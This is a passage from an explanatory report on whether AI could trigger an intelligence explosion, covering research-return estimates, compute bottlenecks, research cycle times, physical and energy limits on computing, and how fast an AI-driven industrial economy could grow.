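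Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, were right and nothing else slowed progress. Each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, though. It implies that twice as many researchers working at once get 2.6 times as much done, whereas duplicated effort should keep λ at 1 or below. With the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1, and about three years if λ were 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden used. Past data constrain the ratio of the two exponents better than either exponent alone, but the timing depends on both.

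### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli also tries to avoid counting better researchers as simply more researchers, as the usual growth equation does. In his alternative, research consists of many different tasks, and AI can do some of them. An explosion must then meet two conditions:

- AI must become cheaper to run quickly enough, so that the same chips supply more and more research labour.
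- The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink quickly enough, or those tasks will hold up the rest.

Each condition has its own version of *r*, and the smaller of the two determines whether progress eventually accelerates. For efficiency, *r* is the 1.07 in the table. For the shrinking human share, Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45. He bases this on the length of tasks AI can complete, which had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. By these estimates, efficiency is closer to the threshold than the range of tasks AI can do.

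Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because it only reflects the ranges he chose for his inputs. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the speed of efficiency progress. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments and what would happen after full automation.

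### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can easily make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. If researchers and chips are substitutes, a million AI researchers could get by with far fewer experiments by designing each one carefully. If they are complements, most of those researchers would be waiting to use the chips.

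The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose that computing power for experiments, *K*, and research labour, *L*, both start at 1 and matter equally. A common formula for the output of research is

output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. Ten times as much labour with the same chips gives an output of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The table shows how much this result depends on σ.

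| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 250,000 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise, though the ceiling can be quite high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That would rule out endless acceleration, but a month could still bring two and a half years of progress.

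The figure of 30 also depends on the starting point. If we assumed that labour and chips mattered equally even at a company with all of today's chips and a single slow researcher, the same formula would limit the company to 30 times that researcher's progress. Real AI companies must have passed that limit long ago. If companies have added chips faster than staff, they may now be short of researchers, and the true limit could be much higher than 30.

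Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests computing and researchers are substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

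Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, to allow that what matters may be how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As models grew, the cost of those experiments rose faster than researchers' pay. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

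The data behind the second result are particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024, which showed one dollar spent on research for every three spent on training. They applied that ratio to every company and every year, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They admit that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

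The disagreement between the two versions is about whether experiments must grow along with the models. If experiments can stay the same size, better software reduces the computing power each one needs, so a company with a fixed number of chips can run more and more of them. If they have to keep up with the largest models, that gain disappears, because the models grow as fast as the software improves. Researchers have predicted the performance of large models from very small ones, which supports the first possibility. But the Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

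Eth and Davidson list other ways to save computing power. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work on improvements that don't need large training runs, such as better tools around a finished model. These would help, but nobody knows by how much.

Even in the middle case, where σ equals 1, a fixed supply of chips greatly reduces *r*. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If that share reflects how much computing contributes to research, extra labour has only a third of the effect, and *r* falls to a third of its measured value. The estimate for training language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the other central estimates in the first table also drop below 1. Ho and Whitfill's figures therefore support an explosion only if *r* is higher than they measured, or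 if AI labour replaces experiments more easily than this case assumes.

### Software gains that came from scale

Past software progress may also have depended on growing computing power because some innovations save more computing the larger the training run. Epoch AI's main evidence for this is an experiment in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained and compared old and new kinds of language model. A modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced, in a training run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10^16.

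If this pattern continues up to 10^23 operations, the total gain is more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from switching to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Measured software efficiency would still have risen every year at companies that adopted both changes and then only built larger models, and estimates of *r* include that rise as a result of research.

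With a fixed stock of chips, this source of progress would run out. In Tadepalli's similar breakdown of Gundlach and colleagues' results for 2012 to 2023, innovations that work equally well at any scale contributed only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year. If only these innovations could continue on fixed chips, *r* would be about 0.1, and progress would slow sharply.

That is an extreme reading of a limited experiment. The largest runs used about 10^18 operations, so the result for 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test the effects of better training data or of further training after a model has learned from text. Companies with a very large fixed stock of chips could still look for innovations that work especially well at that scale.

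Better data may be just as important. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on a larger one's outputs, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% as much training computation. The Epoch AI essay also notes that AI improved over the previous year even though training runs did not grow much, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. If AI researchers could keep improving the data, a shortage of chips might slow them less.

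The essay concludes that the net effect on an explosion is unclear, because faster software progress than earlier studies assumed makes one more likely, but the dependence on scale makes one less likely. Its author leans towards thinking that limited computing power would prevent a runaway acceleration, but gives roughly a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

Experiments could settle more of this than further analysis of old data. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover. They also propose training models with different data but the same algorithms, to separate the effects of the two, and testing how often findings from small models hold for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' experiment partly tests whether such findings hold. Repeating it with the largest models would require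 as much computing as training one, so only a few companies could do it. Chan and colleagues want those companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

### How long each cycle takes

Even if research returns are high and chips are plentiful, a better AI has to exist before it can do the next round of research. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. The usual growth equation leaves it out, which makes little difference when rounds are short. For example, when a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, which people often don't notice. A round of AI research could take months, so leaving out the generation time could matter much more.

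Suppose each turn of the loop takes three months and produces an AI with the square of its predecessor's capability. Starting from 10, capability goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After two years, or eight turns, it is a 1 followed by 256 zeros. This is still finite, because the loop can turn only a finite number of times before any given date and each turn adds a finite amount. The same holds for any loop whose turns have a minimum duration, however short, and however large the gains.

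Ord turns this into a theorem about singular growth, which is growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th turn and Δ*A*ₙ the gain in capability it brings. Growth is singular if and only if

Σ*T*ₙ converges and Σ Δ*A*ₙ diverges to infinity.

Singular growth requires both that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time and that the gains from those turns add up without limit. Suppose the turns last 1 month, ½ a month, ⅓ of a month and so on. Their total length has no limit, so growth can't be singular, however large the gains. If the *n*th turn instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, infinitely many turns fit into about 101 months. Then even gains that shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on are enough for singular growth.

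Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, in which researchers run on the computers they speed up, meets both conditions. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had described the same kind of loop in 1985. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After five doublings, about 3.9 years have passed and computers are 32 times as fast. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half. Each turn doubles the speed, so the speed becomes infinite only because the turns get shorter. Hans Moravec, another computer scientist, later found that speed growing with the square of the number of turns also leads to infinite speed, though growth in direct proportion to that number is too slow.

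Chip designers and factories couldn't produce a new generation in a day and a half. Suppose each doubling takes at least a month. The first five would take as long as before, and after that speed would double every month. Computers would be about 260,000 times as fast by the end of the fifth year, rather than infinitely fast by the end of the fourth.

Ord expects something like this if AI improves itself, and describes four phases:

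1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady percentage rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work, the turns get shorter, and the growth rate rises.
3. The turns can't get any shorter, so growth settles at a much faster but steady percentage rate.
4. AI approaches some limit on its capability, and growth levels off.

The third phase requires each turn to raise capability by the same percentage, which Ord considers plausible. If each turn added only a fixed amount, capability would rise in a straight line instead.

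### How short the cycle could get

The speed of the third phase would depend largely on the minimum generation time, and different parts of AI development have cycles of very different lengths. Developing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades, training a new model takes months, and changing the software around a finished model can take seconds. Ord doubts that the fastest loops could sustain an explosion by themselves. An AI that keeps rewriting the software around it would soon run out of useful changes unless something also improved the model.

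Training is therefore the step most likely to slow progress, and Chan and colleagues report that the longest runs can take three months or more. But companies choose how long to train, and they would have good reason to finish sooner if a model became outdated within weeks. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could use part of that gain to make its next model ten times as large and the rest to cut a two-month run to about three weeks. They think the need to train new models would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, which fits the results of Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

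Using a gain to shorten the cycle leaves less of it for making the model better, and efficiency may not shorten some steps, such as waiting to see how a model performs on long tasks. Nobody has measured the minimum cycle time. If it were three months, an AI that became four times as capable each cycle would be 256 times as capable after a year. If it were one month, the same gain per cycle would make the AI nearly 17 million times as capable.

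Forecasts usually give doubling times, which can hide this limit because they combine the length of a turn with the size of its gain. A doubling time can shrink towards zero while every turn still takes three months. Suppose AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, growth would keep accelerating but capabilities would never become infinite, although anyone using the standard equation might infer that they would.

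Such figures also depend on the measure of capability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether capability grows without limit depends less on the scale, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

Some measures can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes on those tasks becomes infinite, though it may still be poor at everything else.

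Ord's theorem makes infinite growth less likely than the standard equation suggests, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would still bring a decade of progress. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the initial training on text and the later training on problems with checkable answers.

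## How far away the physical limits are

AI can improve only as far as its limits allow, however short its research cycles become. Nearer limits would also lower the top speed of progress, because progress would have less time to accelerate before it had to slow down. A large or very fast rise is therefore possible only if AI is still far from its limits when it takes over its own development.

### What could stop the rise

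Discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that it would end only when AI was as intelligent as anything can be. Ord thinks it could end much earlier, and lists six kinds of limit:

- Intelligence itself has limits. A perfect reasoner would still need to run experiments, and it could still lose a chess game that it started without a queen.
- Resources are finite. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars, and the others are very far away.
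- The best possible silicon chip may do far less with a joule of energy than physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of algorithm on the same chips.
- Training data may lack what AI needs to learn, such as skills that people can't put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have limitations that make it stall before any of these ceilings matters.

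A new kind of chip or algorithm could raise some of these ceilings, so AI capabilities might stall for a while and then start rising again. Two explosions that began with different AIs might also end at different levels of capability.

Nobody knows how to measure the distance to the limits of intelligence. The available estimates are of effective compute, which can grow through better software, better chips and more chips. They leave out obstacles such as regulation, which could stop progress long before it reaches physical limits.

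### Software

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates in its summary that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. Its more detailed estimate is 12. Forethought's companion research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), explains where the figure of 12 comes from.

Forethought estimates that everything a person learns in a lifetime takes about 10^24 operations, or about 10^15 a second for 30 years. It assumes that training an AI as able as top human experts will take 10^29 operations, which is its guess for GPT-6 if GPT-6 is as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2. If an operation is as useful in the AI as in the brain, the brain learns 100,000 times as efficiently as the AI, so software has room to become at least that much more efficient.

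The rest of the estimate is about how far a learning system could surpass the brain. It comes from a paper for Forethought in which Davidson and Houlden consider seven possible improvements.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for each synapse | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Training only on relevant subjects | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
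| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between AIs | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the first five orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

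The largest factor in the table is also one of the most doubtful. It relies on the Chinchilla scaling rule, under which a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of text per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, but at one data point a second it takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years. At that rate, a person would need more than 60 million years of learning to follow the rule. If the rule applied to brains, a model trained in the right proportions could match a brain's performance with about 30,000 times less computation.

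But the rule describes language models, and one data point a second is an arbitrary way to count experience. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* counts bits instead. It estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits in a lifetime and that the synapses can store about the same number. By that measure the brain isn't short of data, and most of this factor could disappear.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that training the AI takes 10^29 operations. If developers train such an AI with 10^26, its software will already be 1,000 times as efficient as Forethought assumed. The gap between the AI and the brain would then be two orders of magnitude instead of five, and the total would fall from 12 to 9.

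Gains this large have no precedent. The largest that Davidson and Houlden cite is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Still, the brain is good evidence that AI can learn much more efficiently. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, point out that brains keep learning throughout life on orders of magnitude less energy than AI needs. A brain that runs on 10 watts uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. Performing 10^29 operations at the efficiency Forethought gives for chips in 2025 would use about a million times as much. There is no comparable evidence that AI can learn several orders of magnitude more efficiently than the brain.

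### Chips and Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always gives off heat. Before a computer erases a bit, it can be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case, so the computer has fewer possible states than before. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the computer has to make up for the loss by heating its surroundings. For each bit, it must give off at least

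E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is therefore enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

A chip that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit answer erases 8 bits, and Forethought raises this to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 10 bits per operation, Landauer's bound would permit about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Forethought estimates that chips in 2025 perform about 10^13 operations per joule, a gap of about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

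Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that much of this gap is probably out of reach for conventional chips. CMOS is the technology behind nearly all of today's processors. Their reference point is Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, which uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation, or about 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

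A transistor that used only the minimum energy would be unreliable, because random heat would keep flipping its bit. Ho and colleagues assume that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much, and an ordinary chip loses most of that energy whenever the transistor switches. An operation also involves many transistors. Even a very simple circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers has about 300, of which perhaps 30 switch each time.

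The wires between transistors probably use more energy than the transistors themselves. A recent chip has to charge about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor that switches. At the usual 0.7 volts, this takes about 8,000 times the energy in Landauer's bound. Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy, because the energy needed is proportional to the square of the voltage. In theory, transistors can work at 0.036 volts. But at that voltage, a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel out the savings.

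Chips also use energy to move numbers between the processor and memory. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures showing that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Chips can fetch less often by using each number many times, but more efficient arithmetic won't save much if most of the energy goes into moving data. Ho and colleagues mainly count the wires inside the arithmetic unit, so their limit is optimistic in this respect.

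"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" estimates that conventional chips could eventually perform 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 4-bit operation takes roughly a sixteenth as much energy as a 16-bit one, so this is about 200 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

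The estimate excludes other technologies that might do better, including chips that use light or analog signals, chips that calculate inside their memory, and materials such as carbon nanotubes. Forethought allows for two orders of magnitude of improvement with conventional chips, and about six if some new technology approaches Landauer's bound. Reversible computers could in principle go further, because they avoid erasing information and can recover energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. Forethought doesn't estimate how much further, and it isn't clear that anyone can make them practical.

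For now, energy is a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore lower the cost of computing for a while without any gain in energy efficiency. But even free chips would make computing only about 11 times cheaper, because the electricity would still cost about $3,000.

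### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is already about as efficient as a conventional computer can be. If so, AI that matches the brain's efficiency will already have most of the possible hardware improvements, which leaves little room for a fast takeoff. In a later essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he criticizes Yudkowsky for claiming that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limit.

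Cannell assumes that a reliable bit takes about 50 times the energy in Landauer's bound. He models a nerve fibre or wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses that much energy to pass the bit on. This gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's wiring. He treats each synapse as an analog device that multiplies with roughly 8-bit precision, which needs about 100,000 charged particles. This gives another 0.1 to 1 watt for all the synapses. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

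He thinks this also explains why the brain is so slow. A computer with the brain's design and efficiency that ran a million times as fast would need about 10 megawatts. If it were also the size of a brain, it would become hotter than the surface of the Sun. Yudkowsky estimates that physics allows the same thinking to run a million times faster, but his estimate depends on the brain being far less efficient than Cannell believes.

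*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, replies that the laws of thermodynamics don't require any of these energy losses. A computer could recover most of the energy that keeps a bit reliable. It could also multiply digitally, which has a minimum energy thousands of times lower than Cannell's figure for analog multiplication. Information can also travel any distance without using energy, as it would on a hard drive drifting through space. Cannell answered that he was discussing the kinds of computer people know how to build, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

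Cannell's minimum for wires seems to be wrong even for conventional ones. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a contest to check his essay. One winner calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry 160 billion bits a second and lose less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre, whereas Cannell had put the minimum at about 10. (A femtojoule is 10^−15 joules.) Byrnes, who also won a prize, pointed out that the voltage on a short wire rises along its whole length at once, so the wire doesn't copy the bit from one piece to the next. The organizer had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but became much more sceptical of it.

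A thick cable would be no use inside a chip, where wires typically lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell may therefore be roughly right about what is practical, even though his theoretical minimum is wrong. The physicist David Wolpert doubts that the brain is so efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, and he expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit.

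Even if the brain is close to the limit, AI can use far more energy than a brain does. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized AI running on graphics chips would need about a kilowatt, so a one-gigawatt power station could run a million of them. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues assume, the electricity for each would cost less than $900 a year. Cannell thinks more efficient hardware might eventually let the world run up to a trillion. Byrnes writes in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that he doesn't think their disagreement directly matters for the risk from AI.

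Cannell's views on software would matter more for takeoff, because more than half of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude come from surpassing the brain's way of learning. He thinks there is only limited room to surpass it. His best example is vision, where people can recognize what they see in about a tenth of a second. That gives neurons time for only a dozen or so steps, and he doubts that any system could do it in many fewer. But he calls his case on software "softer and less quantitative", and he accepts that brains are probably inefficient at skills that became important recently, such as multiplying large numbers. AI research is also a recent skill, so the efficiency of human vision may be weak evidence of how much better AI could become at it.

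### How many chips the available energy could run

Forethought uses energy to estimate how far chip production could grow. In 2025, AI chips used about 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought thinks this share could perhaps rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, or a little over five orders of magnitude more.

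Physics sets this limit, and people would probably stop well short of it. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times as much would take more than half of the sunlight that reaches the ground, leaving little for crops and forests.

The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so capturing all of it in space would add about nine orders of magnitude. The rest of the galaxy's stars would in theory add another 11. Ord expects expansion beyond the solar system to be slow, since even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest other star.

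The table adds up the gains in effective compute under different assumptions, in orders of magnitude.

| | Cautious | Forethought's estimate | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| Better chips | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| More chips | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 10 | 23 | 36 |

The cautious column uses the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for software. It assumes that chips remain conventional, AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and the world's energy supply stays the same. The generous column uses the top of their range and all the Sun's energy, but excludes reversible computing. If AI could match but never surpass the brain's learning efficiency, the cautious figure for software might fall to 2 and the total to 6.

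The cautious and generous totals differ by 26 orders of magnitude, which is more than Forethought's whole estimate. Adding the rows also assumes that the gains are independent, although the best software for today's chips might run badly on a very different kind. Even so, the cautious total is a ten-billion-fold increase. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would equal about ten years of progress at that pace, with software alone accounting for six of them. How long the increase would actually take depends largely on how quickly people and machines can build chips and power plants.

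### Why more computing may not bring equal gains in ability

AI capability doesn't rise in proportion to effective compute. Forethought assumes that the recent relationship between the two continues, so that each roughly thousandfold increase in effective compute brings a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its 13 orders of magnitude of software gains would then produce roughly four such jumps. Better chips would add about two more, and more chips would add two to five. Capability therefore rises steadily only while effective compute grows exponentially.

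Even a few of these jumps could matter a great deal. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a million-fold gain might do. A company with 30,000 AIs as able as top human experts would then have 30 million, each thinking four times as fast. The gap in ability between each AI and a top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. But this estimate, like the GPT comparison, extends a pattern far beyond the range where anyone has observed it.

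On some tasks, extra computing power helps very little. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Even with unlimited computing power and measurements a million times as precise, an AI could extend the forecast by only about 40 days. On other tasks, a little more computing power might make a great difference. Yudkowsky thinks small changes to the brain had such an effect in human evolution.

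Training methods may also limit what AI can do with more compute. Ord thinks that on tasks whose answers a computer can't check, performance could level off even with unlimited effective compute, and AI might remain worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

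## How fast the physical economy could move towards the limits

Forethought estimates that nearly half of the distance to the limits lies in making better chips and more of them, which someone has to design, build and power. AI that thinks very fast might therefore change the world quite slowly. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. Impact depends much more on how people decide to use AI and on bottlenecks in the world.

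### Years of progress per year

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) considers a world in which AI takes over all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. She measures takeoff by how many years of progress in batteries, materials, robots and other physical technology each calendar year would then bring, at the average pace of the past 20 years.

The answers differ by a factor of about a thousand. Sceptics would give a number close to 1, because they think AI might speed up research modestly or only keep it from slowing down. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for a century of progress in a decade, or about 10. In Cotra's fast takeoff, AI needs only months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. A century of progress in a month would be 1,200 on her measure. Even her "slow" takeoff,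 in which AI can't improve very rapidly until robots build its chips and power plants, would make the world unrecognizable within years.

Two people can therefore both expect AGI in 2028 and still disagree widely about what happens next. Suppose one country's AI is six months ahead of its rival's. That lead would amount to six months of weapons technology if technology advances at its normal pace, five years if it advances 10 times as fast, and 600 years if it advances 1,200 times as fast. Cotra thinks disagreement about this speed is the main reason people who expect AGI at about the same time disagree so much about how dangerous it is.

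The highest answers depend on two claims, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). The first is that AI will quickly become far better than human experts, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough such AIs could develop almost any technology within a couple of years. Hardly anyone has studied the second claim, although some technologies are plainly harder to develop than others, as a nuclear weapon is harder than an axe. Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, stating how capable and numerous the AIs are, and working out how long they would need. Such work can succeed. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples from the successes. Until more people try, an answer of 1,200 is little more than a guess.

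### Software, chip technology and chip production

Cotra's slow takeoff requires AI to improve its hardware as well as its software. Forethought describes three feedback loops that could each make AI better at improving AI.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
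| Chip technology | Research at chip companies and their suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build new chip factories | 80% |

Forethought very roughly estimates a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology together, and a 90% chance for all three loops, assuming that regulation and conflict don't get in the way.

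It predicts that AI will take over software first, because AI companies can record their own work and use it as training data. Chip research would come next, because it is more varied and much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another. Chip production would come last, because it needs advanced robots.

A software loop that fizzles on its own could recover once the supply of chips grows. In the growth equation for AI research, the growth rate of software efficiency *A* is proportional to C^λ A^(λ−β), where *C* is computing power. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.7, so that progress slows down on a fixed stock of chips. If *C* grows at a steady rate instead, the growing supply of chips eventually offsets the growing difficulty of research. Software then grows at a steady rate too:

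growth rate of A = λ/(β − λ) × growth rate of C = 6 × growth rate of C.

If computing power doubled every year, software efficiency would eventually double six times a year. At that pace, it would rise by Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude in about seven years.

Forethought finds it fairly plausible that software will improve rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, slow down, and then speed up again as chips improve. It also considers a case in which AI progress doesn't accelerate until robots build the chip factories. In that case, progress would start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and could eventually become extremely fast.

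Chip production is the feedback loop most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. That alone would keep output doubling at a steady pace, and any improvement in the robots would shorten the doubling time. Scarcer raw materials would lengthen it, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

### An economy that builds its own workers

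Robots could expand the rest of the economy in the same way. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calls this an industrial explosion. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that people can manufacture machines but not workers. More factories are of little use today without people to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces rather than investing it. Robots would remove this constraint because they could do the work and be manufactured like other machines.

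A humanoid robot that worked around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour. If it cost $30,000, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. It would also need computing power, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026) gives figures for this. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, and uses about 12 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt data centre could therefore run about 83,000 servers and would cost about $35 billion. Plausible estimates of how much computing a brain does span four orders of magnitude, and on a middling estimate the data centre could replace nearly 11 million workers.

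To find out how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Making machinery takes steel, for example, and making steel takes electricity. From these tables he calculates the fastest rate, *g*, at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made. Output then doubles every

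ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g years.

Binder assumes 2017 production methods, with no new technology except the AI and the robots. He allows for construction delays and more expensive mining. If factories ran as they would in a national emergency, *g* would be 0.59 and output would double every 1.2 years. If they ran nonstop, *g* would be 0.95 and output would double every nine months. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double about every 20 months.

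Today's economy couldn't start growing this fast at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift from making consumer goods to making machines. Binder measures progress by energy production, since everything needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. If people reinvested half of all output and new equipment took half a year to become useful, energy production would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3 years.

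In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of output in automated factories doubles the economy in about five years, and investing only 0.1% still doubles it in about twelve.

### The fastest possible doubling

Better technology could make doubling times much shorter. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder looks for a lower limit on the doubling time by asking how long an energy system takes to produce the energy needed to build another one. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, this energy payback time is ten days. A payback time of *T* limits the growth rate to 1/*T*, so output can't double in less than 0.69*T*, or about a week in this example.

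Silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Most of their material serves to make them last for decades, which is wasteful if the economy doubles every few months. Binder designs a thin plastic film, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil, which only has to last a year. Including iron-based batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. Once he includes delays and the energy needed to build the factories, energy production could double about every 16 days. Across several designs, the shortest doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

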